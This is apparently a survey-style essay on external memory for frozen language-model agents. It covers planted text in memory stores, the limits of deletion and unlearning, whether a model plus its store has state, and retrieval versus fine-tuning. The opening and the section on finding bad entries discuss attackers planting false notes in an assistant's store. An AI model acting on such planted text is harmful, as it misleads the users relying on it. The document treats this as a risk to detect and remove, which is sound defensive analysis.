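The formula assumes that every interaction carries the same risk, that interactions are independent, and that nobody detects or deletes planted text. None of these assumptions is quite true. Attacks may come in bursts, which makes a year without planted text more likely for the same average risk, while a person whom attackers target faces a much higher p. Deletion matters most. If someone removed all planted text at the end of each month, N would never exceed about 600, so the chance that the store held any just before a clean-up would be about 6%.

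### Finding a bad entry

A person can read and correct a stored note because it is text, while removing one fact from a model's weights is difficult. A program can also filter or delete the note without changing the model for anyone else. If the store keeps each user's notes separate, a false note about one person can't affect the answers another person gets.

A program can label each note with its source, so that the reader model gives less weight to an email from a stranger than to something the user typed. The label shows where a note came from, not whether it is true. Labels that a model writes may also be incomplete. Most of the memories that Liu and Zhao found unsupported by their own citations had support elsewhere, so a program that deleted every memory with inadequate citations would lose many good ones.

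A user can inspect a page of notes, but inspecting several thousand is much harder. A user who finds a false note also can't easily tell which other notes a model derived from it unless the program recorded the links.

### What deletion reaches

The simplest way to remove a memory is to tell the assistant to forget it. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 135 such requests on six memory systems, each with up to three language models. A system passed a request if it had stored the fact beforehand, did not reveal it afterward under any of several kinds of questioning, and kept the user's other facts. No system passed more than two of the 135.

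The standard is strict, because one wrong answer about an unrelated fact fails the request. But the separate scores were also poor. On questions about the forgotten facts, no memory system gave a satisfactory answer more than 40.6% of the time. A plain vector store can't act on a request to forget, so it saves the request as another message. LangMem sometimes deleted too much. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it removed facts the user hadn't mentioned, including a street address. These tests covered only requests made in conversation. A delete button that acts on a particular record avoids the need to interpret such requests.

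Even after a wrong record is deleted, its content may survive in a summary. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) concludes that deletion usually changes one copy of a record and leaves the copies derived from it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, hid random codes in 50 chat histories, had a model extract the key facts, and then deleted the codes from the original messages. Gemma 3 12B still revealed a code in 21% of attempts, exactly as often as when they had deleted nothing. Rewriting, removing or redacting the extracted notes brought this to zero. Facts such as a diagnosis may be harder to remove than random codes, because a summary may describe them in words that an exact-match search would miss.

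A summary often draws on several conversations, so deleting every summary that used a deleted message would also remove information from other conversations. The system in *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) records each summary's source messages, so it can tell which summaries depend only on the deleted message and which have other sources. Keeping the original conversations protects against faulty summaries, but it also creates another copy that has to be deleted.

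Someone can sometimes work out a deleted fact from the messages that remain. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long invented conversations, along with ordinary messages that together implied each one. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name its owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse. After the researchers deleted the message that stated a secret and everything derived from it, models given the remaining evidence still inferred 85% to 99% of the secrets.

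The memory systems' own searches revealed far fewer secrets, because they often failed to retrieve all the clues. An assistant that no longer answers a question may therefore still have enough information stored to answer it. When a model chose ten more messages to delete from 20 search results, 39% to 76% of the secrets remained recoverable, although deleting five well-chosen messages would have been enough to erase any one of them. Zhang, Cao and colleagues designed every secret to leave a trail of clues, so ordinary facts may be easier to erase.

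Deletion also has to remove the data from the database's files. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a popular vector database. Searches no longer returned them, but all 500 vectors were still in the index file. The type of index they tested in FAISS, a widely used search library, has no delete function. They couldn't read the files of a third system, Weaviate, but its disk use grew after the deletion.

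Someone with access to the files can recover part of the original text from deleted vectors, which backups can preserve for months. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered about a quarter of the people's names from the deleted vectors of 98 short biographies. They suggest encrypting the vectors and destroying the key when a user asks for deletion, which makes the encrypted copies unreadable unless a copy of the key survives.

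## Does a frozen model with a store have real state?

A false note in the store can change an assistant's answers for a year, and deleting the note can change them back, without any change to the model's weights. The system must therefore carry information from one request to the next.

### The model and its store as one machine

Call the store M and the user's request x. A search R picks some text from the store, the frozen model f writes an answer y, and a program W updates the store:

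y = f(x, R(M, x))

M′ = W(M, x, y)

A machine with state needs these two rules. W often calls a language model too, but that model's weights are also fixed.

Suppose two copies of a cooking assistant run the same model, but only one has a note about the user's peanut allergy in its store. The same request for a noodle recipe can then get different answers because of what happened earlier, so the model and store together meet the test for state that the model alone fails.

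All of this state is in M. A developer who copies the store to another computer and connects the same model gets an assistant that carries on where the original stopped. Restoring yesterday's backup makes the assistant lose today's conversations. The developer can switch to a newer model and keep the notes, though the new model may interpret some of them differently.

Online shops have kept their state outside the server program for decades. A large shop runs many identical copies of that program. When a customer opens their basket, any copy can look it up in a database, send back the page and keep nothing. Engineers call these servers stateless, but the shop as a whole has state, because the basket is still there the next day. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proposes the same division for agents, with the model as a pure function that works on an external memory.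 Such a system is easier to test and to run on many machines.

Zhou and colleagues describe InfiAgent, an agent framework that goes further than most by making its files the only authoritative record of a task, including plans, intermediate results and tool output. At each step the model reads a snapshot of the files and a few recent actions instead of the full history.

A RAG program differs from the shop in how it looks up stored data. The shop's server fetches a basket by the customer's exact number and gets every item in it, while a RAG program gets the passages that best match the wording of a request, which may be a tiny part of what its store holds.

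### Only retrieved text can act

Suppose a store holds 10 million tokens and a search returns ten chunks of 500 tokens each. The model receives 5,000 tokens, or 0.05% of the store. If a second store returns the same ten chunks, the model computes the same probabilities, even if only one of the stores contains a record of a peanut allergy. When a search misses the right records, Zhou and colleagues write, the system "behaves as though it never remembered them at all."

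The two stores are still different states, because another request might bring up the allergy. Computer scientists treat two states as equivalent only if no sequence of later inputs could lead to different outputs. By that standard, a note that no request could retrieve isn't part of the system's state, although it takes up disk space and someone who steals the files could read it.

If a store has one chunk for each meal a user has cooked, a search that returns ten chunks can't show that they made noodles 40 times this year. The program can get around this limit by updating a running total in a single note each time it saves a meal, but only if the developer expected the question. An agent could also search repeatedly and count as it goes, though reading a store of 20,000 chunks this way would take at least 2,000 searches.

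A laptop's processor reads only a few of the 16 billion bytes in its memory at a time. This doesn't limit what the laptop can compute, because the processor can fetch any byte by its number. Similarly, a model sees only a little of its store at once, and what it can compute depends on whether it can reliably reach any part of the store.

### What a fixed window cannot compute

A model with a context window of a million tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 has at most 100,000^1,000,000 possible full windows, a finite number with about five million digits. With randomness off, each window leads to one next token, so the model with its window is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible configurations.

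A frozen model that keeps only a fixed-length summary of earlier text can't compare texts of unlimited length. Suppose the model reads a long document, software replaces the document with a summary, and the model then reads a second document and decides whether the two are identical. There are far more possible long documents than possible summaries, so two different documents, A and B, must have the same summary. If the second document is A, the model gives the same answer whether the first was A or B, and one of those answers is wrong. This happens once the possible documents outnumber the possible summaries, well before a document fills a million-token window.

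Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, compared what one frozen model can compute when different software manages its context. The software makes a large difference:

| What the software does with text that doesn't fit | Memory available to the system |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a summary | A fixed amount, however long the input is |
| Adds each new token to the end of a queue and feeds the model from the front | In proportion to the length of the input |
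| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Unlimited |

Coding agents such as Claude Code use the summary method when they compact a long session, although they can also save files. A larger window gives a model proportionally more working memory. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer whose window is at least as long as its input can solve the same problems as a computer with memory proportional to the window's length. Cui and colleagues object to calling such results Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation, because a longer input may require a new model with a longer window.

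A laptop also has finite memory, so it is strictly a finite automaton. The distinction is still useful, because a user can add memory to a laptop without changing its processor. An external store likewise lets a user add memory to a frozen model without changing its weights.

### A frozen model as a processor

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that an existing model, Google's 540-billion-parameter Flan-U-PaLM, could run any program by using a dictionary as external memory, without any change to its weights. Each name in the dictionary has one value, and a new value overwrites the old one.

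The model had to imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that consists of a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a short list of rules. Schuurmans chose a machine with 15 internal states and two symbols, 0 and 1, that can simulate every other computer if the tape starts with the right symbols. One of its rules is that in state A, if the cell contains 0, the machine leaves the 0 there, moves one cell to the right and switches to state B. The system carries out each step as follows:

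1. The software fetches the prompt for the current state from the dictionary and inserts the symbol from the current cell.
2. The model answers with three short commands, which set the next state, the symbol to write, and a move to the left or right.
3. Simple pattern-matching code finds the commands, changes the dictionary and adds 1 to the position counter or subtracts 1 from it.

The model's command contains a placeholder, and the software replaces it with the tape position. Because the model never receives the position itself, the tape's length can exceed any number the model could handle.

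The prompt depends only on the state and the symbol, which gives 30 combinations but only 29 distinct prompts, because one state ignores the symbol. Schuurmans ran all 29 with randomness off, and the model got every one right. If every possible step is right, a run of any length is right. Nobody can check a RAG system this exhaustively, because the prompts it might assemble are practically unlimited.

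The result was fragile. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable answers to prompts with an "else" clause. It is also fair to ask how much of the work the software did. Cui and colleagues point out that if the surrounding software can run Python, the whole system can compute anything, whatever the model does. Schuurmans had limited the software to simple operations for this reason, but Schuurmans and coauthors still regarded the pattern matching as a weakness in a later paper.

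*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removed the pattern matching and the dictionary. The only memory was a queue of symbols. At each step, the software gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, the symbols at the front of the queue, added the one or two symbols it produced to the end, and dropped the first. With one fixed prompt, the model correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal machine. The queue has no addresses, but every symbol eventually reaches the front. A memory without addresses can therefore support any computation, as long as the model can get back to every symbol unchanged.

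Universality doesn't guarantee speed. According to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), a system with a random-access memory can simulate a Turing machine with a number of model calls proportional to the machine's steps. If each step took one call with a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a million steps would cost $10,000 at Claude Fable 5's input price, for work a laptop does in a fraction of a second. The proofs show that fixed weights don't prevent a system from having state of any complexity, but they don't show that a model will use a memory well without such carefully designed prompts.

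### Can similarity search replace an address?

Schuurmans calls the dictionary an "associative memory", a term people also use for vector search, but the two work differently. To run the same simulation from a vector database, a program would have to store sentences such as "Cell 4,017 contains 1", retrieve the one for exactly the requested cell at every step, and replace it when the cell's value changes.

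Ordinary vector search does not reliably find the right cell or return its current value. The sentences for cells 4,017 and 4,071 would have nearly identical vectors, as would the support pages for two similar error codes. If the program only adds sentences, the old value stays in the store and may rank first, as outdated facts often did in Murshed's test. Even if each search were right 99% of the time, a 100-step run would be free of errors 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step run about once in 23,000 attempts.

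Someone could design vectors that work as addresses. When each query has only one right answer, Weller and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of only six dimensions for a million cells and a margin of 0.1. But training an embedding model to place related texts together doesn't favor such vectors.

Viriyasuthee identifies a more basic limit, which is that an agent with a finite window can write only finitely many different queries. Retrieval can give it unlimited computing power only if the labels on stored items come from an unlimited set and the memory system keeps track of them outside the model. Schuurmans's position counter does this, but common RAG systems don't.

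The limit is easy to prove for a store that only grows and that a program searches by cosine similarity:

1. The cosine between a query and a chunk depends only on those two texts, so adding other chunks never changes it.
2. Once k other chunks score higher than a given chunk for some query, that chunk is out of the top k for good.
3. For each query, only the current top k chunks can therefore affect any later answer.
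4. There are finitely many queries, and chunks have a maximum length, so there are finitely many possible sets of top results.

However large the store becomes, a frozen model that can only add to it and search it this way is still a finite automaton. No real assistant would reach this limit because the number of possible queries is so large, but the second step has a practical consequence. If ten chunks about noodles match a request better than the allergy note does, a search that returns ten chunks will no longer return the note for that request unless someone deletes or changes one of the ten.

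Deletion removes the limit. A program that always fetches the newest note and then deletes it is using the store as a stack, and a program with two stacks can imitate a tape. But finding the newest note takes an exact lookup by date, not a similarity search. Many vector databases can also fetch a record by its identifier, and an agent with file tools can open a file by name. Systems with these exact lookups come much closer to Schuurmans's dictionary than a pipeline that only searches by meaning.

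Exact lookup also saves work. Suppose a task has N parts, and each part needs the results of all the earlier ones. An agent that can't look up earlier results has to recompute them each time, which in Viriyasuthee's analysis takes at least 2^(N−1) operations, or 524,288 for 20 parts. With exact lookup, the work grows in proportion to N² × log N, or about 1,700 for 20 parts before constant factors.

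### Memory trained together with the network

Ten years before most companies used RAG, researchers had built networks that learned to use an external memory. *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) describes a network connected to a table of numbers that it can read and write. A read returns a weighted mixture of all the rows:

r = Σ over i of w(i) × M(i)

If the network puts a weight of 0.9 on one row of the table and 0.1 on another, it reads a blend of the two. Small changes in these weights produce small changes in the result, so ordinary training can teach the network what to write and where to look. After training, the network's parameters can stay fixed while the table changes with each input, so the system is another frozen function with a changing store.

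The network can find a row by producing a vector and looking for rows with similar contents, usually by cosine similarity, or by moving to a neighbouring row. Similarity alone works poorly when the contents are arbitrary. A program that multiplies two numbers has to find the first number whatever its value is, so the number needs a name or a place. In the 2014 experiments, some kinds of generalization required movement by position. *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Soft and Hard Addressing Schemes* (2016) gave each row a learned address separate from its contents.

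These memories were small and short-lived compared with a modern store. The table had a fixed size, as *Learning Operations on a Stack with Neural Turing Machines* (2016) notes, and the dynamic version reset its contents to zero at the start of each episode. Researchers still work on the design, for example in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026). Its main advantage over RAG is that reading and writing are trained together. In most RAG systems, developers train the embedding model and the reader separately, so neither adapts to the other.

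### Carrying internal numbers forward

A model can also carry its own internal numbers forward instead of text. In *LiveMem*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that retrieval only reconstructs the past from records, while a long-running model needs a state that continues when old text leaves the window. They added a memory branch to each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each branch holds a table of 32 × 128 × 128 numbers and updates it with every token, fading some old contents, erasing others and writing new ones. When the window is full, the server deletes the key-value cache for the oldest text, but the tables keep whatever the branches recorded about it.

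The tables take up 72 mebibytes in total however long the history is, as much as the model's ordinary cache needs for 512 tokens. Because the size is fixed, the system is again a finite automaton. But the tables are real state in a way the cache isn't, because a server can't rebuild them from the current window.

Liu, Sun and colleagues trained the branches on tasks in which most of the relevant text had already left the window, and then tested the model with a window of 32,000 tokens, or 8,000 for shorter histories. They also tested it with older text cut off and the tables starting from zero, which shows how much the carried state contributes. The table gives percentages of correct answers:

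| Test | Qwen3-4B | RAG | LiveMem, state emptied | LiveMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval (past chats) | 22.4 | 54.8 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
| LoCoMo (past chats) | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| Several Wikipedia questions at once | 33.6 | not tested | 54.5 | 58.7 |
| Questions about long stories | 31.3 | 23.3 | 35.7 | 37.1 |

LiveMem had the best average over all the tests, 51.9%, compared with 45.8% for the original model and 38.9% for RAG. But most of its gain over the original model remained when the state was empty, so that part came from the extra training. On LongMemEval, the carried state added 0.8 points, or four questions out of 500.

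Liu, Sun and colleagues also report that LiveMem beat the original model by more than ten points on LongMemEval questions whose evidence had completely left the window. The window covered less than a third of a typical history, so there were probably many such questions. If the state had produced that lead, emptying it should have lowered the overall score by far more than 0.8 points.

The average is also unfair to RAG. It leaves out the tests with several questions at once. Liu, Sun and colleagues did not run RAG on these because they judged that a few retrieved documents couldn't cover all the questions. On two sets of Wikipedia questions that each required several documents, their RAG system retrieved only one. Even this weak version did much better than LiveMem at recalling past chats.

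LiveMem's state can't reproduce exact details. When the model had to find short strings hidden in text that had mostly left a 32,000-token window, it scored between 18% and 23%, exactly the same as the original model. With a 256,000-token window, both models scored close to 100% on most versions of the test. Liu, Sun and colleagues recommend adding retrieval or an external store for applications that need exact recall.

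LiveMem's server also deletes the tables when it finishes a request, so a user who mentioned an allergy on Monday would start Friday's chat with empty tables. A developer could save the 72 mebibytes to disk and reload them on Friday. The tables would then also be a record in an external store, but the user couldn't read or correct it.

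## What is lost by keeping experience in a store instead of the weights?

A store can outgrow any context window, and a person can read and correct it. That suits facts, but an assistant also has to handle cases that haven't come up before. Suppose a shop sells 100 products and gives a discount on any bundle of two, following a rule that nobody has written down. Its sales agent is a frozen model with a store, and it saves the discount on every bundle it sells. If the shop has sold a bundle before, the agent only has to find the record. For a new bundle, it has to work out the discount from old records, then start again for the next customer because its weights haven't changed.

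Training on the same records might put the rule into the weights, so the model could apply it with no records in its prompt. Xu and colleagues proved a theorem about how much this could reduce the experience a model needs.

### How many examples each method needs

The theorem is about k concepts, such as the shop's products, and a rule that gives the right answer for every pair. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Two systems receive the same n examples, each a pair with its answer. One saves them in a store that a frozen model searches, and the other trains on them.

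Xu and colleagues assume that the frozen model has a ceiling, a. On pairs that aren't in the store, it answers at most a share a of questions correctly, whatever it retrieves and however it reasons. The minimum for retrieval follows in a few steps:

1. If a pair is in the store, the system finds it and answers correctly.
2. If a pair isn't in the store, the system is right with probability a at most.
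3. With n of the N pairs in the store, overall accuracy is therefore at most n/N + (1 − n/N) × a.
4. To reach a target accuracy T that is higher than a, the store needs at least this many pairs:

n ≥ (T − a) / (1 − a) × N

The shop has 4,950 possible bundles. If the model gets 60% of new bundles right, reaching 90% overall requires storing three quarters of all bundles (0.3/0.4), or 3,713. The agent would get all of those right, plus about 742 of the other 1,237. With 1,000 products, it would need to store 374,625 of 499,500 bundles. These figures are optimistic because they assume the agent always finds a stored record, and real searches often miss one.

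For the system that trains, Xu and colleagues use a standard result from learning theory. The number of examples that is enough grows in proportion to

(d × ln(1/δ) + ln(1/β)) / δ

δ is the share of errors allowed, β is the chance that an unlucky sample misleads the learner, and d measures the complexity of the set of rules the learner chooses from. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula. If the only unknown is one number, such as a discount rate, d is 1, and the formula gives 53 with δ at 0.1 and β at 0.05. If every product has its own unknown number, d is roughly 100 and the formula gives 2,333.

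The theorem does not specify a constant that multiplies both figures, so for 100 products and the more complicated rule, the advantage over 3,713 stored bundles could disappear. The advantage grows with the number of products. For 1,000 products with one unknown number per product, the formula gives about 23,000 examples, compared with 374,625 for retrieval.

Xu and colleagues also construct an example in which the difference is extreme. The rule multiplies two numbers, adds a secret constant c, and takes the remainder after division by a prime. Suppose the prime is 101 and the answer for 20 and 30 is 1. Since 600 leaves a remainder of 95, c must be 7, and a learner that knows the form of the rule can now answer every other question. A frozen model that is bad at this kind of arithmetic would need most of the pairs in its store.

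### Can the frozen model work out the rule?

The minimum for retrieval depends heavily on the ceiling a. For the shop and a target of 90%, it changes as follows:

| Accuracy of the frozen model on new bundles | Bundles the store needs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4,455 |
| 60% | 3,713 |
| 80% | 2,475 |
| 85% | 1,650 |
| 89% | 450 |
| 90% | 0 |

Once the model reaches the target on new bundles, the theorem no longer requires any stored pairs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and list several ways to raise a, including putting more examples in the prompt and least-to-most prompting, in which a model breaks a problem into easier parts and solves them in order. A model may also work out the rule from a few examples and then apply it.

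In their arithmetic example, the learner needs only one pair because it already knows that the answer is a product plus a constant, c. A frozen model with the same hint in its prompt could also find c by subtraction, save it in a note, and use a calculator from then on. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new data, starts without the hint. It adjusts millions or billions of weights and may fit the training pairs without finding the rule. The theorem covers only what a suitable learner could do, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning a language model would work.

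The search can also miss records the model needs. Suppose each product has an unwritten number, and the discount on a bundle of two products is the sum of their numbers. A customer asks about products A and B, which nobody has bought together. The store has discounts of 7% for A with C, 9% for B with D, and 5% for C with D. The answer is 7 + 9 − 5, or 11%, so these three records are enough for a model that recognizes the pattern. But a search for bundles like "A and B" is unlikely to return the record for C and D, which mentions neither product. An agent that can run code could avoid the problem by solving for all 100 numbers at once and saving them in a short table. It would then price every bundle correctly with its weights still frozen.

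Models don't always write down rules this well. In the shopping tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, the lessons a model distilled from many past runs were no better than no memory.

Xu and colleagues also looked for a mathematical reason why a should stay low. If the answer to every pair is random and independent of the others, examples of some pairs give no help with the rest, and a model can only guess. But training on the examples wouldn't help either, because there is no rule to learn. For rules with some structure, they use Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. A model that sees K examples fails to identify the right rule among M equally likely ones with a probability of at least

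1 − (K × ln Y + ln 2) / ln M

where Y is the number of possible answers. In the arithmetic example, M and Y are both equal to the prime, so the formula gives a negative number after a single example and sets no limit at all. The frozen model's ceiling there could come only from poor arithmetic, which a calculator fixes.

An earlier version of this argument contained an error, since corrected. A model that can't identify the rule may still answer nearly everything correctly, because two rules can differ on only a few pairs. A ceiling is guaranteed only if the candidate rules differ on many pairs. Otherwise, someone has to measure *a* for the task in question.

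Nobody has tested the theorem by giving a frozen frontier model and one with updated weights the same experience and computing budget, and Xu and colleagues report no such experiment. Letting agents write and run code has probably raised *a* for many rules, so the theorem is most likely to matter for rules that are hard to put into words or code.

### Facts in the weights and facts in a database

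A store is better than the weights for holding separate facts. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network's size limits how many facts it can hold in its weights, while a network of fixed size can look up any number of facts in a database.

The first half is a counting argument. A network with P parameters of b bits each can be in at most 2^(bP) different configurations. Two different sets of facts need two different configurations, because the same network gives the same answers. The number of parameters must therefore satisfy

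P ≥ (names / b) × Σ log₂(possible values of each attribute)

Houliston and colleagues invented people with a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). The base-2 logarithms of these counts add up to 31.2 bits per person. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts a language model's capacity at about 2 bits of fact per parameter under ideal training, far fewer than the bits in the parameter itself, and cites estimates of up to 3.6. At 2 bits per parameter, each person takes up at least 15.6 parameters, and a million people take up at least 15.6 million.

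When Houliston and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, the networks needed about 8 parameters for each additional fact, or 33 per person, to recall 95% of the facts, about twice the minimum. When members of a family shared a birthplace, address and occupation, a smaller network could learn the same number of facts. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built fact-storing networks directly instead of training them. The parameter count grew in proportion to F × log F for F facts, which matches the theoretical minimum for their setting.

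Houliston and colleagues described an eight-layer transformer for the lookup, whose size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people. It detects which attribute the question is about, writes a database query with the name from the question, and copies the returned value into the answer. In experiments, networks with access to a database still memorized the facts at first. After about 1,000 facts, they learned to write correct queries, which also worked on databases not seen in training, and the required network size stopped growing.

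This database finds a record by exact name and attribute, so the result doesn't carry over to vector search, which can return the wrong record. It also requires questions that name an attribute, and a user who asks what they can cook tonight hasn't named one.

A model's weights usually have ample room for a single user's notes. At 8 parameters per fact, 10,000 notes would take up 80,000 parameters, or one hundred-thousandth of a model with 8 billion. The more serious problem is that training on the notes can damage the model's other abilities. Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned released models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters on 500 to 50,000 invented facts, until each model recalled at least 95% of them. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, fell as the number of facts grew. The small models lost the most accuracy, and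 the larger ones also lost some beyond about 10,000 facts.

Models that learned to query a database instead of storing facts in their weights kept almost all of their accuracy and needed fewer than 20 training steps. However, training was slightly unstable, and Houliston and colleagues had to stop it early to avoid damaging the models. Looking facts up also makes every answer slower, because the model has to write a query and wait for the result.

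### Using new information flexibly

Most evidence suggests that fine-tuning, as usually done, is not a better way to give a model information it needs to reason with, though the weights might still be the better place for such information. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) showed that models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn that "B is A". Models that had learned that an invented celebrity directed a certain film couldn't name the celebrity when asked who directed it. More data didn't help, and a version of GPT-3 with 350 million parameters still did worse than chance on the reversed questions when given 40,000 training documents.

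Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared fine-tuning with learning from context in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) the same invented facts either as training data or in the prompt. On the celebrity questions, the model was almost always right with the facts in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model chose names that had appeared at the end of its training sentences, whatever the question.

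In their other tests, the difference was smaller. They made up 110 categories of animals and objects with nonsense names, linked by facts such as which category belongs to which. When the facts were connected like this, the fine-tuned model answered some reversed questions correctly, perhaps because other facts led to the same answer. It still did worse than the model with the facts in its prompt. Both models did badly on categories with only one fact in the data.

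One of their experiments resembles the setup used by Xu and colleagues. They invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions, trained or prompted the model with some combinations of expression types, and tested it on others. Unseen combinations were about as easy as seen ones. With few examples, the model usually did better when the examples were in its prompt, while fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew. They scored answers by text overlap with the correct answer, which is a loose measure for mathematics, and called the results preliminary.

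A RAG system might not match these results, because it would have to search for the relevant facts. Lampinen and colleagues put all the facts in the prompt, or an eighth of them for the largest set. On some questions, including chains of logical inference, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Nonsense names also made long prompts harder to use. All the results come from one family of models.

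Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having the model read the training data in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and logical consequences, then fine-tuning it on these as well as the original data. This closed most of the gap, and in several tests the fine-tuned model overtook the model with the facts in its prompt. The consequences were implicit in the original data, but training on the original sentences alone didn't make them available. An assistant that moved its notes into its weights would probably need this kind of preparation, which takes computing time for every new fact.

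### RAG compared with fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of the two methods on factual questions. According to Xu and colleagues, it found that retrieval was particularly effective for adding facts and that the success of fine-tuning depended on the training objective.

A comparison from January 2026 shows how much the objective matters. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, collected Wikipedia descriptions of events from 2024, after the knowledge cutoffs of the three models they tested. They had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 write more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions that required combining several facts. Each question had four options, so guessing scores 25%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

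| Model | No new information | Fine-tuned on the event texts | RAG | Fine-tuned on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Training on the event texts helped little, although the texts contained the answers. RAG more than doubled the original scores by retrieving 20 passages, reranking them, and giving the model the best four. Training on questions and answers did best, but it is much less general, because someone has to write questions about every new event and the trained models could only choose among the given options.

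DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same event descriptions. The trained models may also have learned patterns in how language models write right and wrong options. Yang and colleagues warn that supervised training can mix up learning facts with learning a task's format. All three tested models date from 2023, and stronger ones would probably use retrieved passages better.

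The same pattern held on eight-option science questions, though the models may have seen some of the answers before. RAG scored between about 60% and 76%, depending on the model and subject, while training on questions and answers scored between 78% and 87%.

Some evidence favours storing experience, as opposed to facts, in the weights. Xu and colleagues cite ParamMem, a 2026 system that trains an agent's reflections on its past work into weights. It did better than agents that kept such reflections as text, and its lead was larger on new types of question. Xu and colleagues consider this only suggestive, because the two kinds of agent didn't have the same computing budget.

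Agents with frozen weights can also improve with practice. Bi, Hu and Nasir (2025), in *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents*, added a store of past actions to a web-browsing agent. Each record describes the page, the agent's goal, the action it took and what the page looked like afterwards. To choose an action, the agent retrieves records from similar pages and ranks them by how closely their goals match its current one. They tested it with five models on 112 tasks across copies of 11 popular websites.

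On average, the store raised the success rate from 40.3% to 44.1%, or about four more tasks out of 112. It also cut the number of steps from 25.2 to 20.2 on tasks that the agent had completed at least once. The gain in success rate is modest, and all three researchers work for the company that makes the agent. The reduction in steps is larger and appeared with every model. It shows that a store can make a frozen agent more efficient, but only while the store is connected.

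### Changing the weights of a model in use

Developers have several ways to update a model after release. Xu and colleagues list these:

| Method | What it changes | Suitable model size | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Up to 7 billion parameters | Original data |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | A small set of added weights | Any | Original data |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Every weight, with a penalty for changing important ones | Up to 3 billion parameters | Some original data |
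| Self-synthesized rehearsal | A small set of weights, using old material that the model writes itself | Any | None |
| Knowledge editing (ROME, MEMIT) | Weights in the layers that help recall a fact | Any | The fact itself |
| Test-time training | Weights that last for one session | Any | The current input |

Test-time training puts a small network inside the model and updates that network's weights as the model reads, so they carry information about earlier text. Like LiveMem's tables, these weights normally last only for the session. Nested learning, a related proposal from 2025, updates different parts of a network at different speeds, so some change with every new text while others stay nearly constant.

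Knowledge editing tries to change single facts in a model's weights. To change which team Peter Sagan rides for, ROME computes a small change to the weights of a layer that helps produce the answer. MEMIT extends this to thousands of facts at once. But an edit that makes the model name Sagan's new team may leave its answer to "Who rides for TotalEnergies?" unchanged, a failure of the same kind as the reversal curse.

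LoRA is the usual way to give each customer their own version of a model. It leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A contain 65,536 numbers each, which together is 128 times fewer than W. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), the method usually reduces the number of trained weights by two to three orders of magnitude with a small loss of quality. A variant that stores the original weights in 4 bits each can fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card.

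Yang and colleagues used adapters of rank 16 on two matrices in each of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. Such an adapter has 8.4 million parameters and takes up about 17 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Adapters for a million users would take up 17 terabytes, which is affordable to store. Training is a bigger problem, because each user's adapter would have to be trained again whenever their information changed. A server would also have to load the right adapter for each request, whereas all users of a text store can share the same weights.

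Some designs train an adapter for each document instead of each user. *RING* (2026) describes one such method, LAG, which sends each question to one of the adapters. This routing brings back part of the search problem, because the model can't use the right document if the question goes to the wrong adapter.

Training facts into a model also takes time and often fails. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a way for a model to update its weights batch by batch without changing the file its developer released. The test used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and presented each invented fact 24 times. With one of the methods, the model retained 612 of 1,000 facts (61%). With 10,000 facts, it retained 4,130 (41%), which took 3.3 hours on a consumer graphics card.

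The weights had plenty of room left, and the paper attributes the limit at 10,000 facts to training that was far from finished. The 4,130 facts amounted to about 49,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes. A program could save all 10,000 facts to a text file in well under a second, but that wouldn't make a model any better at finding the right one.

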